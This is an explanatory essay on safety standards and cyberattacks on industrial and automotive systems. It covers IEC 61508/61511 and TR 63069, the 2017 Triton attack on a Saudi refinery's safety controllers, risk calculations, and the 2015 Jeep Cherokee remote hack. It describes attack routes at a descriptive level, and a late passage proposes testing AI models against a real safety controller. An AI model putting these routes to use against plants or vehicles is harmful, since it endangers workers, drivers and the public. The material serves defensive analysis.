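In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. In clause 7.4.2.3 of the second edition, the engineer *shall* determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, which now include malevolent or unauthorised action. If the engineer finds that such an action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, a "security threats analysis" *should* follow. Clause 7.5.2.2 then recommends a vulnerability analysis for any threats identified, to specify security requirements.

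So the only binding step is to identify the hazards. Ladkin points out that engineers have not agreed on what a security threats analysis is, or even on what to call it. More seriously, under these clauses the security requirements need not address the threats, and the finished system need not meet those requirements. A company could record that an intruder might open the valve, skip both recommended analyses, and still conform to the two clauses.

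A strict assessor could reasonably argue that the general duty to reduce risk applies to every hazard on the list, whatever its cause. This is of limited help against attacks, because the usual way to reduce risk is to add a safety function, and the intruder may be able to disable that too. The engineer also needs a likelihood to work out how much reduction is enough, and there is rarely a credible one for attacks.

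Even the binding step covers only what is "reasonably foreseeable". Ladkin uses Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that had entered a carefully guarded Iranian uranium centrifuge plant, to show how hard this is to judge. Many people would say that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it in 2009. Now that it exists, others can copy and adapt it, which makes a similar attack foreseeable. But an ordinary company with a few centrifuges might still argue that no government would bother to attack it. Companies could make the same argument about Triton, malware that attackers used against a certified safety controller in 2017. Two competent analysts could disagree about whether to include either attack, and the standard provides no way to settle the disagreement.

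### The process industry's stronger rule

IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. It contains rules for the safety instrumented system, which uses a separate controller, sensors and valves to shut the plant down when a process becomes dangerous. The 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, was still current in the collection that the IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026.

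Clause 8.2.4 of that edition says "shall" where IEC 61508 says "should". Somebody has to carry out a security risk assessment to identify the safety instrumented system's vulnerabilities, and it must contain:

- a description of the devices it covers, which may include the ordinary control system and anything else connected to the safety instrumented system;
- the threats that could exploit vulnerabilities, including deliberate attacks on hardware and software as well as human error;
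- the possible consequences, and how likely the events are;
- consideration of the different phases of the system's life, from design to maintenance, and of any further risk reduction needed;
- the measures taken to reduce or remove the threats, or references to them.

Clause 11.2.12 then requires the design to provide the necessary resilience against the risks identified. This fills most of the gap that Ladkin found in the general standard, because the assessment's findings must affect the design. IEC 61511 also requires access protection on the maintenance interface, which engineers use to change the controller's program or bypass parts of it.

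Requiring a likelihood brings back the problem that Bishop and Ladkin described. Clause 8.2.4 doesn't require a number, so an assessor can write "low" or "medium", but these words can't be used in a SIL calculation. According to a note to the clause, the plant's owner usually has the information the assessment needs and the supplier usually doesn't, so the duty can fall on the owner. A supplier can then sell a controller suitable for SIL 3 before anyone has assessed the network it will join.

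### Weaknesses already found in nuclear plants

Ladkin checked the two standards against ten kinds of weakness in nuclear plants, drawn from a 2015 report by the London think tank Chatham House. Operators had plugged phones and tablets into USB ports in the control room to charge them. In 1992 a maintenance contractor working remotely had passed malware from his own computer into a plant's control system. His secure connection did not prevent this, because it carried the malware along with his legitimate work. Other plants had undocumented internet connections, or devices that still had their factory passwords.

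Ladkin concludes that the clauses in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 would not eliminate any of the ten. This is right in the sense that neither standard forbids charging a phone in the control room or requires anyone to change a factory password, but it seems too harsh on IEC 61511. A competent assessment under clause 8.2.4 ought to find a factory password on the safety controller, and clause 11.2.12 would then require the designers to deal with it. A poor assessment might miss it, however, and neither clause contains a test for telling a poor assessment from a good one. IEC 61508 makes the further analysis optional, so Ladkin's criticism of that standard is hard to answer from the text.

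The standard's defenders, as Ladkin reports them, argue that detailed security measures belong in IEC 62443 because safety and cybersecurity are different qualities of a system and need different documents. IEC 62443 has separate parts for plant owners, the firms that assemble control systems, and the makers of components. Its users divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between the zones. It has four levels of protection, which, unlike the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, are not based on failure rates. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

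There is a good case for keeping the technical measures in a separate series, IEC 62443. Twelve years passed between the first two editions of IEC 61508, and a list of approved defences from 2010 would be of little use today. But this doesn't explain why IEC 61508 refers to IEC 62443 only in notes, which are not binding. The IEC could have left every technical measure in IEC 62443 and still required engineers to carry out the threat analysis and meet the resulting requirements. The HSE issued its own guidance on industrial cybersecurity in 2017, which Ladkin describes as very specific about how to deal with vulnerabilities in particular devices.

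### The assumed security environment

In May 2019 the IEC published guidance on using the two families of standards together, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually known as IEC TR 63069. It is a technical report (TR), which gives information and advice but sets no requirements. According to its introduction, the committee's overall question was whether to manage safety and security in cooperation, as one integrated system, or separately.

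TR 63069 distinguishes a safety domain, where assigned people follow IEC 61508, from a security domain, where assigned people follow IEC 62443. The two domains meet in the "security environment", defined as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Ladkin described the procedure this implies in *IEC TR 63069* (2019), a message to the mailing list where he had debated Bishop. Security specialists assess the threats and choose countermeasures, which together make up the security environment. Safety engineers then analyse hazards assuming that security is assured, and development otherwise continues as usual.

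This appeals to safety engineers because, inside the security environment, they get back the fairly static list of causes that Bishop described, and their failure rates keep their earlier meaning. It also lets each group do the work it knows. But it fits awkwardly with clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508. That clause includes malevolent action in the safety engineer's hazard analysis, whereas TR 63069 assigns foreseeable misuse to safety and the prevention of malevolent action to security.

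Ladkin's main objection is that the procedure does not require anyone to check whether the threat assessment is complete. If the security team overlooks the contractor's laptop, the safety team will assume a protection that doesn't exist, and its SIL calculation will be the same as if it did. He called this "inappropriately rash", and in a 2020 conference paper, *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, he described the notion of a security environment as "overly-strong". The problem is the word "effective" in the definition, because nobody can promise that every relevant countermeasure will work against an attacker who is looking for one that doesn't.

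He prefers the approach of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which describes a security environment partly by listing the threats and the people or programs that might carry them out. A safety engineer can then see that a threat missing from the list may not be covered. An explicit list would suit a safety case better than a blanket assumption, because somebody can examine and dispute it.

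The requirements of the two domains can also conflict. In a follow-up message the next day, Ladkin gave the example of an airport terminal, where an engineer who wants the vending machines to be always available needs the terminal open day and night, while a security engineer wants it open only when guards are on duty. In a plant, a control panel that locks after several wrong passwords keeps intruders out, but may also keep out an operator during an emergency. Ladkin asked which standard requires anyone to compare the two sets of requirements and resolve the conflicts. TR 63069 has a clause on trade-off analysis and places the safety and security assessments within a higher-level risk assessment, but it is a technical report, so neither is mandatory. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, wrote that the IEC had circulated a proposal to turn the report into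 a binding technical specification with few changes.

### The same assumption in OPC UA Safety

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, and OPC UA Safety extends it to messages that people's safety depends on, such as an order to stop a robot. Designers of safety messages worry about loss, delay and corruption. A checksum, a short number calculated from a message's contents, reveals most accidental corruption. It is a poor defence against deliberate attack, because an attacker who knows the formula can calculate a valid checksum for a false message.

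The *Security policy* clause in the OPC Foundation's specification leaves protection against that attacker to others. It states that an appropriate security environment is necessary and that the final application must undergo a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443, but that the specification itself sets no security requirements. The clause explains that compliance tests leave security out because "it is assumed" that the underlying mechanisms already provide enough of it.

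The OPC Foundation's earlier wording was more explicit, describing an adequate reduction of the risk from malevolent attacks as necessary for "a meaningful application of this document". The current clause omits that sentence but makes the threat analysis a firmer requirement. The arrangement is sensible for a specification that will be used in thousands of different plants, since its writers can't know who might attack each one. But it leaves the company that assembles the system, the last in the chain, to make sure that an assumption the component makers have already relied on is true.

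### The third edition

By 2019 the IEC's maintenance teams had two opposing proposals for the next edition of IEC 61508. Ladkin's would have changed the "should"s to "shall"s, replaced the vague names for the analyses, and required the finished system to meet security requirements that address the vulnerabilities found. The other would have removed malevolent action from the hazard analysis.

Ladkin suspects that support for the rival proposal has as much to do with how companies are organised as with principle. Safety departments consist mostly of specialist engineers, while security departments have traditionally looked after fences, locks and guard dogs, and in many companies the two are ill-equipped to work closely together. He argues that removal would conflict with a company's legal duty of care, which covers hazards from any source, and would leave the HSE without a complete yardstick.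 Ladkin was in a small group of specialists that discussed the two proposals, and when the duty of care came up, the chair remarked that "we are not concerned with the law here".

Neither proposal won outright. A committee draft went out for comment in autumn 2022, and Ladkin complained that it left cybersecurity out "essentially completely". But the IEC's draft for voting (2025), circulated that February, still required engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in hazard analysis. It also kept the 1998 exclusion of precautions, including the cross-reference "see k) above", which was out of date because item k had become item l. According to a note in the draft, a company can demonstrate conformance with a safety case showing that it has met all the relevant binding requirements. For attack, the company would have to show little more than that somebody had considered it in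 the hazard analysis.

One stronger sentence in the 2025 draft called it "essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases of the system's life to protect functional safety if a cybersecurity assessment identified a reasonably foreseeable risk. The scope statement that the IEC (2026) has since issued for the edition omits this sentence, though the full text may include it. The statement makes clear that the IEC 61508 series sets requirements for malevolent action arising from a security risk only in the hazard and risk analysis phase. For the rest, the series refers readers to IEC 62443, the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, and TR 63069.

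Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC's record still listed the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

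## The 2017 Triton attack on a plant's shutdown system

A safety instrumented system exists to shut a plant down when the ordinary controls fail. In June and August 2017, intruders put malware into one at a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Investigators called the malware Triton (also called TRISIS or HatMan), after the Triconex safety controllers it targeted. Both times the controllers shut the plant down, and the malware did no physical damage.

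American prosecutors describe the plant only as a foreign refinery. The British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy. In 2019 E&E News, an American energy news outlet, identified it as Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre complex on the Red Sea that Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical launched as a joint venture.

The French company Schneider Electric makes the Triconex controllers, which have redundant processors and constantly test themselves for faults. The podcaster Jack Rhysider, who interviewed the first investigators, quotes a promotional film that credits the controllers with more than 600 million hours (about 68,000 years) of operation without a failure on demand. That record is good evidence that the equipment rarely breaks down, but not that it resists attack.

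### From the office network to the controllers

Much of the detail comes from an American indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. A grand jury returned it in June 2021 and prosecutors unsealed it in March 2022. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* stresses that an indictment is an allegation. The indictment's account of the route through the plant's computers does, however, fit what investigators found on site.

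The intruders got into the company's office network in May 2017. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* says the indictment does not explain how, but E&E News attributes the breach to a poorly configured firewall. The intruders then used stolen passwords and a server that stored historical plant data to reach an engineering workstation, the kind of computer used to write the safety controllers' programs and load them over the network. Julian Gutmanis, who led Saudi Aramco's investigation according to E&E's sources, told Rhysider that his team traced the intruders from an outside connection, through a buffer network, to the workstation.

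The firewall and the buffer network show that somebody had planned for intruders, but the safety system could still be reached from outside. Plants often have a practical reason for such connections. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), the US government's technical analysis of the malware, advises plants to disconnect safety controllers from any network they don't need, but notes that this may be impossible where other software relies on live data from the controllers.

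The one remaining barrier was physical. Each controller has a key switch and accepts a new program only when the key is in the "program" position. Somebody had left at least six keys in that position. Rhysider puts the walk from the control room to the controllers at ten minutes. An engineer who followed the rules would make two round trips for every change, one to turn the key before loading the program and one to turn it back afterwards, and so spend about 40 minutes walking. The control room received daily alerts that keys were in the wrong position, and operators cleared the alerts.

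Leaving the key in the "program" position would count for little in an ordinary reliability analysis. The controller still reads its sensors and trips when the process becomes dangerous, so its chance of failing by accident hardly changes. The key's position matters mainly when somebody wants to load a program that the plant's engineers did not write.

### Two shutdowns

In June the intruders installed an early version of Triton on a controller connected to the sulphur recovery and burner systems. According to Dark Reading, the controller's own checks triggered an emergency shutdown within minutes. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the unit on site and then in their laboratory, and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

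E&E reports that analysts consider this a missed opportunity. The device had apparently malfunctioned, so the specialists looked for a fault, as a safety engineer would. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) observe in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that the plant called in security specialists only after repeated failures. The habit of leaving attacks to another department had affected the diagnosis as well as the original analysis. They recommend training operators to consider an attack when they investigate a fault.

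The intruders returned with a version customised for the plant's controllers, and it copied itself from one controller to others over several hours. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, during the Saudi weekend, the controllers shut down part of the complex. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), a joint advisory by American agencies, puts the stoppage at several days, while E&E puts it at more than a week.

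The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware, which caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. Self-checks that Schneider Electric had built in to catch faults also caught an attacker's mistake. Designing equipment to fail safely helped in this case, but the checks would not necessarily have caught malware without the bugs. The first version of the malware had lasted minutes and the second lasted hours. ICS-CERT saw no reason to think the attackers had not since fixed the remaining bugs, and Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have confirmed in test environments that the malware can work.

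### How investigators found the malware

Plant staff found records of unauthorised program changes made on a Friday night and an unexplained remote session on the workstation, but they still were not sure it was an attack. When Gutmanis first heard about the problem, the plant wanted a security analyst to join a telephone call about "mechanical issues". He asked a few questions and arranged to fly there.

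His team suspected an insider at first. They compared the programs on the workstation with those running in the controllers and found differences in the inputs and outputs. His colleague Naser Aldossary then noticed a folder on the workstation named after a brand of printer, and an engineer told him that the plant had no such printers. The folder contained part of Triton. The team copied the computer's contents. When they later checked the original machine, somebody had deleted the tools.

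By then the managers had restarted the plant, because leaving it idle was extremely expensive. Some of the affected controllers were meant to shut it down if hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill quickly, reached a dangerous level. Aldossary told Rhysider that he walked outside and wondered whether he should be breathing the air. The intruders also kept their access. When the plant began sending login codes by text message, they redirected the codes to themselves, and later broke into a file server to learn how the company had responded.

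Schneider Electric's account changed as it learned more. SecurityWeek reported that the company initially said there was no evidence the malware had exploited a vulnerability in its products. At a conference in 2018, its director of cybersecurity, Andrew Kling, said the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in one controller model. The company released a corrected version that June, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions remained in use.

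Schneider Electric also advised customers to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the cabinets, and display an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position. This is sensible advice, but the Saudi plant already had alerts about the keys and its operators ignored them. The FBI later advised regular audits of the keys, which address that problem more directly. ICS-CERT found that once Triton is installed, an attacker can communicate with it whatever position the key is in, so turning the key back is not enough. None of the measures ICS-CERT listed was a complete solution.

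### What the attackers may have wanted

A safety instrumented system does not run the process, so a correctly functioning plant carries on as before when the system is disabled. ICS-CERT explains that people could be hurt only if the attacker also disturbed the process or something else went wrong while the protection was disabled.

Petro Rabigh hired the American security firm FireEye to investigate, and Rhysider reports that FireEye considered three possible aims. The attackers might have wanted to trigger false shutdowns that would cost the company money, to reprogram the controllers so that the plant could keep running in an unsafe state, or to reprogram them and also create the dangerous condition. In a passage that Security Affairs quotes, FireEye stated with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by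 accident. The indictment alleges that they designed Triton to make the system operate unsafely while appearing normal.

The malware's design counts against the first possibility. Marina Krotofil, who analysed it at FireEye, describes a program that sat in the controller's memory and did nothing until it received a particular message. Someone who only wanted to stop production would hardly need so much concealment. But investigators never found the part that would have caused damage, and E&E's sources believed that the attackers meant to keep their access and wait. There is strong evidence that the attackers wanted to be able to disable the protection, but much weaker evidence that anyone had decided to cause an accident.

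Krotofil's experience shows how easy it is to misread intentions from code. One evening she saw a function whose name ended in "ext", took it to mean "external", and learned from a photograph of the circuit board that the device could also control valves. Her hands shook with fear. She later worked out that "ext" stood for "extended" and that the function only wrote larger blocks of code.

The motive is also uncertain. FireEye linked the attack to the Moscow institute with high confidence, but could not rule out that employees had acted without its approval. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and some observers thought the plant might have been a convenient place to practise. There is some evidence that the group had wider ambitions. FireEye found the same group at a second facility. Tripwire reports that the group had been inside that company's network for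 nearly a year before it reached the safety workstation. According to the indictment, the conspirators also studied similar American refineries in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, manipulated the process itself, which investigators did not find Triton doing. It altered the programs of the controllers that ran the centrifuges and showed operators normal readings while the damage was happening. An attacker who combined Stuxnet's method with Triton's could push a process into danger and prevent the shutdown. Stuxnet also spread on removable drives, which carried it into the plant's isolated network. Isolation would have made the Saudi attack much harder, but a safety case should not treat an isolated network as immune to attack.

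### Why the layers failed together

Chemical engineers usually protect against a serious accident with several safeguards. To estimate the accident rate, they multiply how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard then fails. This method is called layer of protection analysis.

The following example is illustrative, and none of its figures come from Petro Rabigh. Suppose that a control fault overpressurises a vessel 0.1 times a year. Three safeguards stand between the fault and a rupture: an alarm that prompts an operator to act, a safety instrumented system, and a spring-loaded relief valve. They fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. If they fail independently, the rupture rate is

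0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year,

or one in a million years.

Now suppose that once a century an attacker gets far enough into the plant's computers to cause the overpressure, silence the alarm and disable the safety instrumented system. Only the relief valve is left, so attacks add

0.01 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per year,

or one rupture in ten thousand years.

| | Accidental causes | One attacker |
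|---|---|---|
| Overpressure begins | 0.1 per year | 0.01 per year |
| Alarm and operator response fail (computer-based) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Safety instrumented system fails (computer-based) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails (mechanical) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ruptures | 10⁻⁶ per year | 10⁻⁴ per year |

Attacks begin the sequence a tenth as often as faults do but cause a hundred times as many ruptures. The assumption of independence fails here, as it did with the boiler's shared password, because the attacker causes the overpressure and both computer-based failures together. The analyst should therefore count them as one event.

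*If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) sets out the assumptions behind such calculations: the plant and its controls change little over time, component failures are random and independent, and the people involved are honest and well-intentioned. An analyst who accepts these assumptions excludes deliberate attack without stating that it is out of scope.

Making the accidental figures more pessimistic does not solve the problem. Under IEC 61511, analysts cannot assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1. Ed Marszal, who runs the American consultancy Kenexis, considers this figure too high for most real control loops. If the loop in the example really fails only once in 50 years, the accidental rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the attack rate remains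 10⁻⁴. Buying a safety instrumented system that is ten times as reliable does not help against an attacker either, because the attacker can disable that one too.

The example's weak point is its invented rate of one attack a century, but the same calculation can show how rare attacks would have to be before they stopped mattering. At one successful attack in ten thousand years, attacks would contribute 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, the same as the accidental rate. An owner who wants to ignore attacks therefore needs to believe that they are considerably rarer than that, and it is hard to see what evidence could support this belief.

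A safety engineer also has reason to worry about an intruder in the safety instrumented system who merely waits and never plans to hurt anyone. If malware has disabled that system and nothing else, an ordinary control fault leads to a rupture at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per year until someone notices.

### Reviewing hazards for attack

Marszal and Jim McGlone developed a method, the security PHA review (PHA stands for process hazard analysis), that finds scenarios in which every safeguard can fail together. Marszal presents it as a practical way to carry out much of the security risk assessment in clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511. It reuses the plant's existing hazard study, which already lists causes, safeguards and consequences, and works as follows:

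1. Take each scenario in the hazard study and ask whether an attacker could produce its cause over a network. A control loop counts as hackable if it runs on a computer that can communicate with others. A worker who adds two bags of an ingredient instead of three does not.
2. Ask the same about each safeguard. An attacker may be able to change an alarm's setting or bypass a safety instrumented system, but cannot reach a spring-loaded relief valve through the internet.
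3. If the cause or any one of the safeguards is not hackable, set the scenario aside.
4. If all of them are hackable, consider how bad the consequence would be, and add a safeguard that is not hackable, such as a mechanical valve or a purely electrical or pneumatic trip.
5. Where no such safeguard makes sense, give the equipment a higher security level under IEC 62443. Marszal suggests that level 2 may be enough if the worst result is a minor injury, and level 3 or 4 if several people could die.

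The method does not require an attack frequency or a list of attack techniques. An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to attack a system. In *If it is not secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green argues that nobody can show such a tree to be complete, since it includes only the attacks its writers could imagine. The review largely avoids this problem by assuming that an attacker can take over anything on the network. Its results therefore stay valid when somebody discovers a new flaw in a controller, but they need revising when somebody connects a standalone device to the network.

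The yes-or-no test is also the method's main weakness. In the example above, the control loop, the alarm and the safety instrumented system are hackable and the relief valve is not, so the review would set the scenario aside. Yet the calculated rate is one rupture in ten thousand years, a hundred times the rate the owner thought the plant had achieved. One mechanical safeguard prevents an attacker from causing a rupture at will, but it may not reduce the risk to the original target. For severe consequences, it would be better to assess the reliability of the remaining safeguard as well. A second relief valve that failed independently 1 time in 100 would reduce the rate of ruptures caused by attack to one in a million years.

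Any gaps in the hazard study also carry over to the review. StJohn-Green and Wetherill object to checking only whether an attacker could cause the events in an existing study, because an attacker may make possible a condition that the study excluded as not credible. They imagine an attacker commanding pumps to set up oscillations while the sensors give false readings. If the engineers who sized the relief valve did not allow for the resulting pressures, its failure probability of 0.01 is also wrong. An attacker might also change the recipe on a worker's screen from three bags to two, which would make Marszal's example of a harmless scenario hackable after all.

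Mechanical safeguards don't suit every hazard. A relief valve prevents a vessel from bursting, but it can't detect a hydrogen sulphide leak or trigger an evacuation, and venting a toxic gas may itself be dangerous. Jeffries and colleagues list other physical protections, including containment dikes, remote sites for hazardous equipment, and safety logic built from relays. All of these are still vulnerable to physical sabotage, so the plant also needs locks and guards. The hazard study becomes sensitive too. Marszal calls it an instruction manual for blowing up the plant if it reaches the wrong people.

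### AI and the cost of an attack

Kling described the Triton attackers as having "unlimited resources", and they knew a great deal about one model of controller. If AI makes such attacks easier, it weakens the argument that nobody would go to so much trouble to attack an ordinary company.

The Triton attackers began in an ordinary company network. If AI lets more people carry out that first stage, the example's rate of one attack a century may be too low. At one attack a decade, the rupture rate would rise to 10⁻³ per year. But the example counts only attacks that gain control of both the process and the safety system, so easier break-ins to office networks would not necessarily raise the rate in proportion.

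The later stages require different skills. An AI model that can break into an office network may be unable to load a program into a safety controller whose key is in the "run" position, or to work out which valve movements would rupture a particular vessel. Triton worked only with one controller model and a few of its software versions, and the attackers still made mistakes that shut the plant down twice. AI might make that specialised work easier too. Researchers could test this by giving an AI model access to a real safety controller connected to a simulated process, and measuring how often it could cause a dangerous condition without triggering a shutdown.

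## The 2015 Jeep Cherokee hack and recall

The Triton malware worked on one model of safety controller, and the attackers had to break into each plant separately. Carmakers install the same software in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, many of which have their own mobile-phone connection. In July 2015 Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive and Charlie Miller of Twitter used such a connection to interfere with a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they did it. Within days of the demonstration, the manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, although no part had failed and the company knew of no injuries.

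### The university experiments of 2010 and 2011

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes, locks and radio. They exchange messages over internal networks, usually a type called CAN (Controller Area Network). In principle, any computer on such a network can send messages to any other. This lets a car turn up its radio as it speeds up, or tighten the seat belts when a crash is likely, but it means the radio might also be able to send messages to the brakes.

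In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, connected to the internal network of a car that Valasek and Miller believe was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. They falsified the speedometer, stopped the engine, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics pointed out that anyone able to plug into the network could just as easily cut the brake lines.

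The team thought this was a fair objection. A year later, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues looked for ways to break into a moderately priced sedan without touching it. They got in through the tools that mechanics plug into cars, a doctored song on a CD, the hands-free Bluetooth system, and a call to the car's built-in phone. Any of these was enough to take control of the car's other systems. In one test, a single command reached two cars more than 1,000 miles apart; for safety, it only made them chime. In another, the researchers remotely unlocked a car and started its engine so that an accomplice without a key could drive it. The accomplice drove only forwards and backwards because the researchers did not want to break the steering lock.

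Checkoway and colleagues also asked why carmakers had left these routes open. Until cars had outside connections, anyone close enough to tamper with the electronics could do as much damage by hand, so manufacturers had no need to plan for a distant attacker. That changed when they added the phone. The way carmakers buy software made things worse. Nearly all the flaws were at points where code from different companies met. For example, the supplier of the phone modem's software allowed messages about ten times as long as the code connected to it could handle. Carmakers often could not look for such mismatches because they bought finished units without seeing the source code. A car could therefore be open to attack even if every supplier had met its own specification.

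The researchers knew of no attacks outside research and called terrorist scenarios, such as disabling the brakes of many cars at once, highly speculative. They thought theft and eavesdropping were more likely.

The industry was slow to give up the argument about physical access. In their next project, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, Valasek and Miller took remote entry as already proven and connected directly to a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. They added control of the steering, which computers in newer cars could operate for automatic parking. Toyota replied that it and the rest of the industry concentrated on preventing wireless hacking, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure". Nobody had yet broken into a Toyota remotely, but the 2011 experiments had shown that one carmaker's wireless defences could fail, and Toyota gave no evidence that its own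 were better.

### From the Jeep's radio to its brakes

Valasek and Miller then compared the designs of a large number of vehicles, looking for one with many outside connections, few internal barriers, and plenty of features that let computers move the car. The 2014 Cherokee was one of three that stood out, and they could afford it. They add that this does not show that other makes are safer.

The Jeep had two CAN networks, one for the brakes, power steering, engine, transmission and airbags, and the other for comfort features such as seat heating and air conditioning. The Uconnect entertainment unit, made by the supplier Harman, connected to both. The unit also had a mobile-phone link through the carrier Sprint and accepted commands over that link without checking who had sent them.

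After taking over the entertainment software, the researchers still had to remotely replace the software on a second chip inside the unit before they could send messages to the brakes. This chip handled the CAN networks and was the main barrier between the internet side of the unit and the rest of the car, but it did not reliably check that new software came from the manufacturer. Once the researchers had replaced its software, no further barrier separated the unit from the steering or the brakes.

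The attack's range grew as the work went on. The first version used the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which reaches about 32 metres and few owners paid for. The researchers expected Sprint to block traffic between its customers' devices, but it did not, and Valasek in Pittsburgh found he could reach Miller's Jeep in St. Louis.

| Access | What the researchers could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment unit only | Read the car's location; change the radio, fan and screen; disable the radio's knobs | No speed limit reported |
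| Ordinary messages on the car's networks | Operate turn signals and locks; falsify the engine-speed display | No speed limit reported |
| Diagnostic messages, normally used by mechanics | Stop the engine; disable the brakes | Most of the car's computers ignore them above about 5–10 mph |
| Steering commands | Turn the wheel as the parking assistant would | Full control only at low speed |

The speed limit on diagnostic messages is a useful safety feature, but it works only if the attacker cannot falsify the car's speed reading. As another defence, the Jeep's brake computer switched collision prevention off when it received conflicting orders from the researchers and the real collision-prevention system. The Prius they had tested earlier could be tricked into braking. As at the Saudi plant, checks for irregular behaviour hindered the attackers. For full control of the steering, the researchers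 first had to silence the real parking computer, which they could do only at low speed.

The attack could still cause harm. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, the researchers cut the Jeep's transmission during the *Wired* test drive and later disabled its brakes, and it ended up in a ditch. CERT/CC, a public clearing house for software vulnerabilities, said the vehicles' safety systems "mitigate, but do not completely prevent" such an attack.

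### How many vehicles were reachable

To estimate how many vehicles an attacker could reach, Valasek and Miller searched Sprint's network for entertainment units that answered, without breaking into any of them. One session found 2,695 vehicles, with 21 duplicates. They then used a method that ecologists use to count fish: mark a catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up later. If there are few repeats, the population must be large. The version they chose gives

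2,694 × 2,694 ÷ 19 ≈ 382,000 vehicles,

with a margin of about 89,000 either way, or 292,000 to 471,000. The recall covered nearly four times as many vehicles as the central estimate, and the researchers concede that theirs was "a bit low". One possible reason is that the method assumes every vehicle is equally likely to turn up. If a delivery van that is on the road all day turns up more often than a car in a garage, there will be too many repeats and the estimate will be too small.

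The number matters because of how attacks differ from breakdowns. Suppose that a brake fault occurs by chance once in 100 million hours of driving, and that each of 1.4 million vehicles is on the road for an hour a day. The whole fleet would have

1,400,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.014 faults per day,

or one about every ten weeks. Somebody with a working attack could cause the same fault in a large number of those vehicles on one afternoon, though in the Jeep's case mainly in those that were moving slowly. Valasek and Miller warned that the attack could even spread by itself, since a hacked vehicle could search for others and infect them.

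### From product improvement to safety recall

The Jeep's manufacturer, FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, knew about the weakness before the researchers reported it. In a chronology for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, FCA US (2015) wrote that an outside security test had found it in January 2014. A communications port had been "unintentionally left in an open condition", and the radio's firewall let outside devices through by default. Harman started work on a fix immediately, and improvements went into new vehicles from July 2014, but owners of existing vehicles had to wait until July 2015.

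FCA US initially planned a free software update instead of a recall. Its regulatory committee approved the update and letters to owners on 14 July 2015, and the company released the update two days later as a "product improvement". NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July. *Wired* published its article the next day, and NHTSA asked for a formal safety recall that same day. FCA US objected that nobody had reported a real attack and that Sprint was closing the long-range route. The committee met again on 23 July and decided that the vulnerability was not a defect under federal law, but agreed to a recall.

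Because the fix was a safety recall, NHTSA supervised the repair and FCA US had to report how many vehicles it had fixed. The recall also reduced reliance on Sprint's network block. According to a copy of NHTSA's recall summary, *NHTSA Recall #15V461000*, the block might not cover every vehicle and did not address other ways into the vehicles. FCA US mailed owners a USB drive with the new software. By July 2017, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the company had dealt with 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6%.

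### What the company admitted

FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) acknowledges most of the facts that would support calling the vulnerability a defect. It says an attacker could take remote control of vehicle systems, which could expose people in or near the vehicle to "a potential risk of injury". But the company said it had not determined that a defect existed, and said more bluntly in its public statement, "No defect has been found."

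The recall report also stresses how hard the attack was. It required extensive technical knowledge, a long time to write the code, and physical access to "a subject vehicle". This is true, but the vehicle the researchers needed was a Jeep of their own to study, not the victim's. Their effort shows how hard it was to develop the first attack, but not how hard it would be to repeat it.

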